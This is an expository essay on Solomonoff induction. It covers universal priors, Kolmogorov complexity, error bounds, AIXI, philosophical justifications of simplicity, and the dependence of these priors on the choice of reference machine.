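# Choosing a universal prior for computable environments, and revising it on evidence

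## Programs as hypotheses: the setting and its terms

A universal prior assigns starting probabilities to a class of hypotheses that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed the best-known example in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction. Statisticians already had a rule for revising probabilities in light of data, but they had no agreed way to choose a prior, the probabilities assigned before any observation. Many philosophers think no such way exists. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls this the "Bayesian establishment view". On that view, rational people must hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them by a fixed rule, but their choice of prior is up to them, and every prior will work well in some circumstances and badly in others. Advocates of Solomonoff's theory reply that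 the theory of computation supplies a prior that works well in all circumstances.

The environment is whatever produces a string of bits, 0s and 1s. An observer who has seen the string so far must give probabilities for the next bit, knowing only that some program could produce the string, perhaps with a source of random numbers. The hypotheses are therefore programs, or the probability distributions over strings that programs can compute. Using only bits loses little generality. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and even concept learning all reduce to continuing a sequence; an ornithologist's notebook becomes a string with a 1 for each black raven and a 0 for each raven of another colour. The restriction to computable environments is a substantive assumption. Sterkenburg recalls a quip by the statistician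 Schervish that nature is not obviously subject to the limits on computation that bind statisticians.

### Odds and bits of evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. To compare two hypotheses, take the odds between them before the observation and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

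Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from a website of mathematical explanations, gives an example. Either Andrew or Betty is picking up a traveller at the airport, and the traveller thinks the two equally likely. The car is blue, which is twice as likely if Andrew is driving. It honks, which is four times as likely if Betty is driving, and it has arrived early, which is twice as likely if she is. The odds for Betty are therefore 1/2 × 4 × 2 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. In base 2, each doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, so the blue car contributes −1 bit for Betty, the honk +2 and the early arrival +1. The total is +2 bits, which is again odds of 4 to 1.

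By the same sum, a hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 2^20, roughly one to a million, needs 20 bits of evidence, a likelihood ratio of about a million, to reach even odds. In a medical example from Arbital, about 1 in 100,000 of a group of Chinese blood donors had HIV, and a positive screening result was about 500 times as probable for an infected donor as for an uninfected one. A positive result is therefore nearly 9 bits of evidence, but it raises the odds of infection to only about 1 to 200. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of exactly zero, its log odds are minus infinity, and no observation can raise its probability.

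Observations affect a Bayesian comparison of two hypotheses only through the ratio of their likelihoods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out. Any particular record of a hundred coin tosses is extremely improbable under most hypotheses about the coin, but if it is equally improbable under the two being compared, the odds between them do not change.

Soares (2016) distinguishes bits of data, of information and of evidence, and notes that all three count factors of 2. In Solomonoff's theory, a program 20 bits longer than another starts 20 bits of evidence behind it. Suppose the shorter program gives each observation probability 1/2, as for a coin toss, while the longer one correctly predicts each observation with probability 1. Each observation then gives the longer program one bit of evidence over the shorter one, so after 20 observations the two are equally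 probable.

### Machines, programs and complexity

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The standard choice is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine when given a coded description of that machine and its input. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own code, so the theory fixes one, called the reference machine, and measures all program lengths on it. Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters.

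Description length gives a measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. One consists entirely of 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other came from a random source, and the shortest program for it has to spell out the digits, so the program is about as long as the number. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x. No program can compute K(x) for every x. Finding a program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), but proving that no shorter program prints x requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does. Some of those programs keep running with no sign of whether they will ever print anything.

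Prediction needs a slightly different kind of machine, because an environment's output may never end. A monotone machine reads its input tape in one direction only and adds symbols to its output but never changes those already there. It can print the start of a history after reading a few bits of program, then read and print more. A finite input p is a minimal program for x if the machine, having read p, prints something that begins with x, and no shorter initial piece of p is enough. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) warns against taking "minimal" to mean "shortest". On a universal machine, a string that has any minimal program has infinitely many, most of them long.

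The minimal programs for a given x form a prefix-free set, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another. If both 10 and 101 were on the list, a tape starting with 101 would count twice. On a prefix-free list every tape counts at most once, so the values 2^−|p|, where |p| is the length of p in bits, add up to no more than 1 (Kraft's inequality). Prefix-free codes also let a universal machine detect where the description of another machine stops and that machine's input starts. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses a code that starts with a run of 1s ending in a 0, followed by the length of the description in binary and then the description itself. The run gives the number of digits in the length. For example, a five-bit description might be preceded by 1110, which shows that the length has three digits, and then 101, which is 5 in binary.

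### The Solomonoff prior

Now put coin tosses on the reference machine's input tape. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program p is 2^−|p|, one half for each bit. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the total chance that the machine's output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, the sum running over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x

Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. Rathmanner and Hutter derive the formula from a principle of indifference that seems unrelated to simplicity. They treat all tapes of some great length L as equally likely. A program p of |p| bits begins 2^(L−|p|) of them, because the remaining bits can be anything, so its share of the total is 2^−|p|. Shorter programs get more weight because more tapes begin with them. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

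A toy machine with four programs illustrates how the prior works. The machine is not universal, but the arithmetic is the same. If it reads 0, it prints 0s forever. If it reads 10, it prints 01 over and over. If it reads 110, it prints 01 once, then keeps running but prints nothing more. If it reads 111, it copies the rest of its tape, which is filled by coin tosses, to the output. Suppose the observer sees a 0 and then a 1.

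| Program | Output | Weight at the start | After 0 | After 01 | Share after 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… | 16/32 | 16/32 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… | 8/32 | 8/32 | 8/32 | 8/13 |
| 110 | 01, then nothing | 4/32 | 4/32 | 4/32 | 4/13 |
| 111 | the tosses that follow | 4/32 | 2/32 | 1/32 | 1/13 |
| Total | | 1 | 30/32 | 13/32 | 1 |

The second bit rules out the program that started with half the weight. The minimal programs whose output begins with 01 are 10, 110 and 11101, which contribute 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, so M(01) is 13/32. The odds form gives the same answer. Program 10 starts at 2 to 1 over the copying program. The observations have probability 1 under program 10 and 1/4 under the copying program, which is equivalent to coin tossing, so the odds become 2 × 4 = 8 to 1, the ratio of the posterior weights 8/13 and 1/13.

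For the third bit, M gives 17/26 to a 0 and 1/26 to a 1. These add up to less than 1 because the remaining 8/26 belongs to program 110, which never outputs a third bit. M is therefore only a semimeasure, meaning that M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), whereas for a probability distribution they must be equal. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens the shortfall to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, since a framework that can encode anything in bits should also be able to encode the end of the universe, and regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity.

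No computable predictor can cover all computable environments, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. That sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on the right answers for it. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by widening the class of hypotheses to all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce ever higher estimates that approach its value, even if nobody can tell how close they are. A program can list all these semimeasures, which is impossible for the computable distributions. M itself belongs to the class, because we can approximate M(x) from below by running every program in parallel and adding 2^−|p| to a running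 total each time a program p prints x.

The gain is limited because a prediction is a quotient of two values of M, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are not even lower semicomputable. A computer can approximate them in the limit, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

Levin's wider class gives M its other form, as a weighted average of distributions. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes it as

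ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

where ν runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. Here the hypotheses are probabilistic environments, and simple ones count for more. The two formulas agree to within a constant factor. That may seem odd, given that M adds up deterministic programs only, but the toy machine shows how it can be. Its copying program, with a weight of 1/8, is the hypothesis of a fair coin, and the randomness is simply the part of the tape that the machine has yet to read. The match is exact for whole families of priors. In the representation theorem that Sterkenburg presents, the priors that come from feeding coin tosses to some universal monotone machine are precisely those that come from mixing the semimeasures with some computable set of weights.

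The mixture form shows that, for every ν in the class, M(x) is at least a fixed positive fraction of ν(x). This property is called dominance, and M's error bounds follow from it. Neither formula includes running time, so a program that takes a billion years to print its first bit has the same weight as one of the same length that prints it instantly. Speed priors, which penalise the delay, are the main alternatives to M here.

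### From predicting to acting

A predictor's forecasts do not affect the bits that follow. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls such systems passive. A chess player is active, because its moves affect what it sees next. An active agent works in cycles, taking an action and then receiving an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are therefore programs that take actions as input and return observations and rewards. The agent may never get the evidence it needs to settle a question if it never takes the action that would produce it.

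AIXI is the agent that Hutter built on Solomonoff's prior. It gives every computable environment a weight that falls exponentially with the environment's complexity, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and chooses its actions to maximise expected total reward under the resulting mixture. Other agents may do better in a particular environment, but, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, none has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with those weights. AIXI is uncomputable, as M is, so it has to stand outside the computable worlds it reasons about, an oddity that *Embedded Agency* (2019) stresses.

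AIXI is optimal relative to its prior, assuming that the agent keeps applying Bayes' rule whatever it observes. Both the choice of prior and the commitment to Bayes' rule are open to dispute. The designer must choose a starting prior, such as M or a speed prior. The agent may later receive observations to which that prior assigned a probability of, say, 2^-100, and must then either update as usual or conclude that the prior was a mistake.

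## Why weight environments by simplicity

An agent that expresses its ignorance by treating every possible history as equally likely never learns anything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and observations show that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and for each possible value at 0, 19^15 of them take that value. An agent that weights all functions equally therefore still gives each value a probability of 1/19.

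Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because a list of past problems and their solutions is itself the beginning of an unknown function, and the same counting argument applies to it. We therefore need some preference among hypotheses before we see the data. The usual argument for preferring hypotheses with short programs is that the resulting predictor comes with a guarantee.

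### A bound on total error

The guarantee rests on dominance. In its mixture form, M is a sum of terms 2^−K(ν) × ν(x), one for each lower semicomputable semimeasure ν. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Since the mixture and the program-counting form of M agree to within a constant factor, there is a positive number c, the same for every x and ν, such that

M(x) ≥ c × 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

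To get from here to prediction, charge a predictor −log2 p each time it gives probability p to the bit that then appears. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1/4 costs two, and certainty in the right bit costs nothing. The probability of a whole string is the product of these successive forecasts, so M's total charge on x is −log2 M(x), and ν's is −log2 ν(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

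−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 ν(x) + K(ν) + log2(1/c)

M's total loss exceeds that of any rival in the class by at most the length of the rival's program plus a constant, however long the string gets. Sterkenburg points out that such a bound holds on each individual sequence, not just on average.

Suppose a deterministic 100-bit program generates the whole sequence. Coin tosses would produce that program with probability 2^−100, so M(x) is at least 2^−100 for every string x that the program prints. Let M predict whichever bit it makes more probable. When that prediction is wrong, the bit that appeared had probability at most 1/2, so M(x) falls by at least half. Since M(x) starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−100, M makes at most 100 wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

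The same 100-bit limit also restricts how often M can be unsure. Giving the true bit a probability of 0.9 uses up about 0.15 bits, so M can give it 0.9 or less at most 657 times. Hutter proves a neater bound, that the differences between 1 and the probability M gives each correct bit add up over the whole sequence to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

No other predictor could do much better on every string. Each of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits has a program only slightly longer than the string itself, and any predictor averages 50 errors per string across them.

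If the environment is partly random, even an agent that knows the true distribution μ makes errors, so the bound applies only to the errors beyond those. Hutter shows that when each decision can lose up to one unit, the square root of the expected total loss under M exceeds the square root of the lowest achievable loss by at most √(2 × K(μ) × ln 2), apart from a constant. If K(μ) is 100 bits, that is about 11.8. An agent that relied on M would then lose at most about 12,500 units where an agent that knew μ would lose 10,000, and at most about 1,024,000 where the latter would lose a million.

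M also avoids a failure of older priors. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace initially treated every proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After 1,000 black ravens, his rule gives a probability of about one half that the next 1,000 will also be black. But it gives a probability of zero that all future ravens will be black, no matter how many black ravens have been seen, because "all ravens are black" is a single point in a continuous range of proportions and so starts with no weight. M gives that hypothesis positive weight because a very short program can print 1s forever, with each 1 representing a black raven. Hutter shows that the probability M assigns to the hypothesis then approaches one as more black ravens are seen.

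### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound limits the number of errors but not their timing. Hutter calculates that after a run of n 1s, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^−K(n) to the next bit being 0. The number 2^20 has a very short description, so M assigns a much higher probability to a 0 after 2^20 1s than after a typical number of about the same size. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but notes that people did have reason to worry about software on 1 January 2000.

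The bound on total errors can also be too large to be useful. If every observation is the same picture, and the picture takes a million bits to describe, the bound permits about a million errors. Hutter gives a better bound for this case, which limits future errors by the number of bits needed to describe the environment to someone who has already seen the data. After one picture, this description takes only a few bits.

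The derivation does not require the weights to be 2^−K(ν). If each ν has any positive weight w(ν), the same steps limit the excess loss to −log2 w(ν). Hutter argues for 2^−K(ν) on the grounds that no computable set of weights can improve on it by much. Suppose a 50-bit program computes rival weights that give the true environment a weight of 1/2. That environment can then be described in about 51 bits, using the program and a one-bit code that picks out the environment. M's bound is therefore at most about 50 bits worse than the rival's.

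That is a good reason to think M's weights are safe in the long run, but many other priors are equally safe. For example, a prior could put half its weight on M and half on the hypothesis that the sun, having risen every day until now, will never rise again. This prior gives every string at least half the probability that M does, so its total loss exceeds M's by at most one bit, and all of M's bounds hold for it with one bit added. Yet tonight it would give a probability above one half to the sun never rising again. Dominance limits a prior's total loss over an unlimited future but places almost no constraint on its next prediction.

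### A predictor that nobody can run

M is incomputable because calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine this. Suppose someone has run all the short programs in parallel for a year, and one 10-bit program has still printed nothing. If it eventually prints x, it contributes 2^−10 to M(x), which may be more than all the programs found so far contribute together. Otherwise it contributes nothing.

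Hutter answers that M can serve as a gold standard, which practical methods such as file compressors approximate crudely. But the error guarantee does not carry over to the approximations. Putnam's argument shows how to construct, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. If the approximation to M is a 10,000-bit program, that sequence has a program only slightly longer, so M would make little more than 10,000 errors on it.

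*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) bases its dilemma on two problems with M, that it is incomputable and that it depends on the choice of reference machine. A computable predictor can still have the same form of guarantee as M if it covers only the sequences that programs can produce within some time limit. Speed priors make a similar trade-off.

The bounds also assume that the true environment belongs to the class. If it doesn't, the only guarantee that still holds is the one comparing the agent with rival predictors.

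### Why the weights must shrink

A second argument for favouring short programs is that an agent cannot give equal positive probability to infinitely many hypotheses, because the total would exceed 1. This argument does not depend on a theorem about errors. Schmidhuber makes it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* against the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion to give all mathematical structures equal statistical weight.

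At most 1,024 programs can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. Since that is a finite number of programs, they have a maximum length, and every longer program has a probability below 1/1,024. The same reasoning works for any other positive threshold, however small, so every prior over programs must give very little probability to sufficiently long ones, whatever its designer intended.

The requirement that a prior eventually fall with program length is much weaker than Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a prior could give a probability of 1/1,024 to each of 1,000 programs that are a million bits long, and spread the remaining 2 per cent or so over all the others, including every shorter one. A prior can even rise with length for as far as any observer will ever look before it falls.

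The same counting argument applies if we list the programs in any other order instead of by length: all the programs beyond some point have tiny probabilities. So a prior has to favour the early part of some list. Occam's razor adds that the list should run from simple to complex, but the counting argument doesn't determine the order. If we swap the probability of the program that prints 1s forever with that of a million-bit rival, the new prior still gives tiny probabilities to all the programs beyond some point.

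M halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. This exact rate has a separate defence, because it follows from treating all input tapes as equally likely. Hutter notes that the No Free Lunch theorems also assume a uniform distribution, but M passes its uniform distribution through a universal machine first, which makes learning possible. Both the uniform distribution over inputs and the machine are still choices.

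### Simplicity from a computable world

Schmidhuber tries to derive the missing preference from the assumption that the history of our universe is sampled from a formally describable probability distribution P. This means that a program can output a series of estimates for each probability that settles on the right value. Only countably many of the uncountably many possible distributions meet this condition, so the assumption excludes almost all of them. Schmidhuber calls it a major inductive bias but says there is no physical evidence against it. *The New AI* describes the stronger assumption in Solomonoff's theory, that P is computable, as "apparently harmless".

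From describability Schmidhuber derives that any particular universe without a short description is improbable. The reasoning is easiest to follow when P is computable:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into consecutive pieces, one for each possible history, and make each piece as long as its history is probable.
2. A history with probability 2^−k has a piece of length 2^−k, and a binary fraction with k digits is enough to point to a place inside it.
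3. Anyone who has the program for P can reconstruct the pieces and read off the history. The history therefore has a description of about k bits, plus the length of the program for P and a few bits of bookkeeping.

If the shortest description of a history is 1,000 bits long and P has a 100-bit program, the probability of that history under P cannot be much more than 2^−900.

This applies to each complex history individually, and it is compatible with a world that is almost certainly complex. Suppose P is the distribution over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. P has a very short program, and every sequence of tosses, including a thousand 0s in a row, has probability 2^−1000. Fewer than one sequence in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself, so the coin will almost certainly produce a history with no short description. Schmidhuber acknowledges a similar limitation for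 one of the priors he considers, and writes that Occam's razor is then only "partially justified". Under that prior, the most complex histories together keep a positive probability, so an observer might be living in one of them.

The result also gets weaker as the program for P gets longer. If the law that governs the universe takes a million bits to state, histories with descriptions of up to about a million bits need not be improbable. The assumption that P has a finite description doesn't limit how long that description can be.

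### Does the justification assume its conclusion?

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that justifications of this sort establish only what they already assume. He mainly criticizes an argument he reconstructs from the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors prefer continuations that make the data more compressible, and that Solomonoff proved these predictors reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

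Sterkenburg restates both premises. "Essentially every case" means every case in which the environment is effective, his word for lower semicomputable. By the representation theorem, Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the effective Bayesian mixtures of all effective environments. The argument then reduces to the claim that predictors which assume an effective environment are reliable if the environment is effective.

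The same could be claimed for any assumption. If a predictor puts positive weight on every environment in a countable list and updates by Bayes' rule, its predictions will converge to the truth if the truth is on the list, even if the list consists entirely of incomputable sequences. Simplicity does affect how fast the predictor learns, since the bound for each environment is the number of bits in its weight. But small bounds for simple environments are useful only if the environments the agent will meet are simple, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

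The objection succeeds against the textbook argument. It has less force against Schmidhuber, who needs a real proof to get from a describable P to the improbability of complex histories. But someone who doubts that nature favours what we can describe will doubt Schmidhuber's premise for the same reason. Sterkenburg thinks this doubt is reasonable, because computability concerns what we can calculate and there is little ground for treating it as a constraint on the world.

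He suggests that it works better as a constraint on predictors. Any prediction method that people can design is presumably computable, even if nature is not. The loss inequality compares M with its rivals on every sequence, whatever the sequence's source, so M would be the best that anyone can do. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly defended induction as a method that succeeds if any method does.

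In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg also finds this version inadequate. A bound on total loss does not guarantee that M's forecasts will converge on the right bits whenever some rival's do. In fact, for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. The larger problem is that a restriction to computable methods excludes M itself, so nobody can carry out the method that is supposed to be the best anyone can do.

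The most recent reply, from Ebtekar and colleagues, gives up on absolute simplicity. They concede that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, since one can always design a code that gives short codewords to whatever the prior favours. They instead defend a preference for accessible hypotheses. They call all the information an agent already possesses its vantage point, and they measure program length on a universal machine that can look this information up. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long when spelled out, shorter as a compressed file, and shorter still as a command that downloads it. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who knows where to find the play.

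They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. A program with next year's sports results built in would win easily, but losing to it doesn't show a flaw in the reasoning of an agent that had no way of finding that program.

This position is more defensible than the textbook's, and it supports a more modest conclusion. It gives an agent a reason to use the prior to guard against being outpredicted by methods within its reach, but no reason to think that simple worlds are more probable. If every method within reach fails, the prior will fail too. The ideal also remains incomputable, as Ebtekar and colleagues accept. Because two agents with different information will measure the same program differently, the choice of machine used to measure programs now matters a great deal.

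## The choice of reference machine

"The Solomonoff prior" refers to a family of priors. A hypothesis has programs of different lengths on different universal machines, so each machine has its own prior M. Two of these priors can lead to opposite forecasts from the same data. The invariance theorem is usually cited as reassurance because it limits how far any two of them can differ.

### The invariance theorem

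Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, some string of bits turns it into a copy of V: once U has read that string, it treats the rest of its tape exactly as V would. The string is an interpreter, like a Lisp program that runs programs written in Python. Put this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, and the result is a program for x on U. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

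K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every string x. An interpreter for U on V gives the same kind of inequality in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant that does not depend on x. The same construction shows that M_U(x) is at least 2^−c × M_V(x), and M_U's total loss therefore exceeds M_V's by at most c bits.

If c is 100, the choice of machine hardly matters to someone compressing a million-bit file. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks toward zero as the string grows. But Sterkenburg warns that if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything". This problem applies to an agent with one particular history to explain, because its string is already fixed.

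Even a short interpreter can greatly weaken a guarantee that is an average over environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies predictors trained on data from a universal mixture, calculates that a change of machine can multiply an environment's weight by up to 4^c, where c is the length of the interpreter in bits. One factor of 2^c comes from the difference in program length and another from rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For a 10-bit interpreter, the maximum factor is about a million. The guarantee keeps its form on the new machine, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter.

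### A machine with a favourite hypothesis

The constant can be as large as we like, because we can build a machine around any hypothesis we favour. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. But we can build another machine that prints s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the ordinary machine on the rest of its input. The new machine is still universal, since it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

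The same trick works on forecasts. Suppose that on the ordinary machine a 10-bit program prints 0s forever, and a 30-bit program prints 1,000 0s and then 1s forever. A tailored machine gives the latter sequence the one-bit code 0, and runs the ordinary machine after a 1. Leaving all other programs aside, this is how things stand after 1,000 0s:

| | Ordinary machine | Tailored machine |
|---|---|---|
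| Program length for "0s forever" | 10 bits | 11 bits |
| Program length for "1,000 0s, then 1s" | 30 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds for "0s forever" | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 99.9 per cent |

If the next bit is a 0, the favourite drops out. Each remaining weight is half of what it is on the ordinary machine, but a forecast is a ratio of weights, so the factor of one half cancels. The two machines give identical forecasts from then on, so a single false favourite causes only one bad mistake.

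But a designer can favour more hypotheses. For example, a machine could assign the codes 0, 10, 110 and so on to 1,000 false hypotheses, where hypothesis k predicts 100 × k zeros followed by ones forever. It would run the ordinary machine only after reading 1,000 ones. If the true sequence is all zeros, M on this machine gives a one a probability of just over one half at 1,000 different places, and the next bit is zero each time. The invariance theorem permits this because the interpreter for the ordinary machine is now 1,000 bits long.

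The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem about language in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language's basic operations. The green hypothesis sounds simpler, but the grue hypothesis has the shorter program on a machine whose basic operations suit "grue".

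One response to this arbitrariness is to count only what holds on every machine as a prediction of the theory, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) does. For example, on every machine the probability of another 1 approaches 1 as a run of 1s gets longer. This removes the arbitrariness, but the restricted theory is no help to anyone who has to forecast the next bit, because after a run of any particular length, some universal machine gives 0 a higher probability than 1.

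### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proved that Solomonoff's coin tosses and Levin's mixtures give exactly the same class of priors, which is the core of the representation theorem.

Each working program on a universal machine consists of a codeword for some other machine followed by a program for that machine. Grouping the programs by codeword turns M into a mixture in which a codeword of n bits contributes a weight of 2^−n. The reverse construction, from a mixture to a machine, splits each weight into powers of one half and assigns a codeword to each power. An environment with weight 3/8, for instance, gets a codeword of two bits and another of three, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. This works for any positive weights that a program can approximate from below.

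Choosing a reference machine means choosing a weight for every environment, and requiring a prior to be a Solomonoff prior rules out very few opinions. For example, a prior that gives half its weight to the sun never rising again is the Solomonoff prior of some machine.

Wood and colleagues also showed that the class of universally dominant priors, meaning the lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate all the others, is strictly larger than the class of priors that universal machines produce. A universal machine always has programs that copy another program's output for a given number of bits and then stop, so M(x0) + M(x1) falls short of M(x) by at least a fraction that depends only on the length of x. But a dominant prior can be changed to remove the shortfall at the first bit, by halving its value on every string of two or more bits and setting the probability of each possible first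 bit to exactly 1/2. The result still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but no universal machine produces it. Young (2026) explains the intuition in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, which is that a machine that always prints a first bit cannot imitate one that prints nothing.

The usual convergence proofs require only dominance, so they also cover these extra priors. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the additional properties of a true Solomonoff prior help with prediction.

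### Averaging over machines

Even if no machine is privileged, averaging over all of them can preserve the bias that comes from choosing one. An agent cannot weight infinitely many machines equally, so it has to choose weights, and that choice can favor some machines arbitrarily. For example, if Müller's ordinary machine and his tailored one each get half the weight, the arbitrary million-bit string still has a probability above 1/4.

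Young proves that any weighted mixture of all the Solomonoff priors is itself the Solomonoff prior of some single machine, provided that the weights are positive and a program can approximate them from below. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior is such a mixture. Averaging therefore only produces another Solomonoff prior, and it replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of weights, which are in effect a prior over priors.

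Young aims to describe learning from a collection of separate sequences, where updating the weights amounts to switching to a machine that suits the collection better. Data can correct a poor starting machine in this way. The bound on the total excess loss again depends on the starting weights, since the loss in bits is at most −log2 of the true source's starting weight.

Müller tried to derive the weights from the machines themselves, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. His tailored machine needs one bit to become the ordinary machine, but the reverse takes about a million bits. In his construction, a universal machine reads random bits, and each bit can change which machine it behaves like. If one of the two possible bits would make it lose its universality, it always gets the other. This produces a random walk from one universal machine to another. If the walk had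 a stationary distribution, meaning long-run frequencies that did not depend on where it began, those frequencies would be natural weights. The tailored machine would have a small weight, because the walk would seldom reach it.

The walk has no stationary distribution. Müller proves this with an endless chain of universal machines, A1, A2, A3 and so on. Machine An reads n bits. If they are all 0s it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. These chances shrink so fast that the probability of never leaving is

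1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29

A walk can reach the start of this chain from any universal machine, and each time it does, it has a 29 per cent chance of never coming back. Each machine's frequency therefore goes to zero in the long run. Müller likens the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but someone has to choose the set, and Müller shows that emulation cannot settle this choice either. If we relabel the outputs of all the machines in such a set by some computable rule, such as exchanging 0s and 1s, the machines emulate one another exactly as before. They therefore have the same stationary weights, but the probabilities are now assigned to different strings. The same ambiguity arises in physics when two people describe the state of a gas, one listing the particles'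 positions first and the other their velocities first. Both descriptions are complete, but their complexities may differ.

Müller concludes from this that every attempt to eliminate the choice of machine must fail. His theorems cover only the emulation walk, so they don't prove this wider conclusion, but it is hard to see a way around his argument. Anyone who says that some labellings are more natural than others needs a measure of naturalness, which is what the reference machine was supposed to provide.

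Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone adopt one simple machine as a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out. Individuals can still write programs in the languages they prefer by treating the interpreters for those languages as information they already have. If everyone uses the same machine, the constants in the theorems are small and the same for everyone. This makes agents' results comparable, but it gives no reason to think that hypotheses with short programs on that machine are more likely to be true.

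### Convergence and computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often answer the problem of machine dependence by saying that the differences disappear as data accumulate. To the separate complaint that M is incomputable, they answer that a computer can approximate it. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two replies undermine each other. The argument has five steps:

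1. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so, once normalised to be true probability distributions, they give probability zero to the same events. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their greatest disagreement about any event then shrinks to zero with probability 1 as they see more of the same data.
2. No physical agent can compute a Solomonoff prior, so what the agent actually uses is some computable approximation.
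3. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
4. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, in which case the theorem about convergence does not apply.
5. A later theorem, by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, implies that at least one of the two priors then gives positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the agents towards maximal disagreement.

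A simple case shows how polarisation can happen. One agent is certain that the bits are fair coin tosses. Another splits its weight equally between that hypothesis and "0s forever". After twenty 0s, the second agent's odds are about a million to one that only 0s will follow. Each further 0 makes it more confident, while the first agent still gives the next bit even odds and an endless run of 0s a probability of zero.

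The machine's influence is thus guaranteed to fade as evidence accumulates only for priors that no agent can use. We could require all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same events. But every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, so the agents would then have to agree in advance on which patterns will never occur, the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was meant to make unnecessary.

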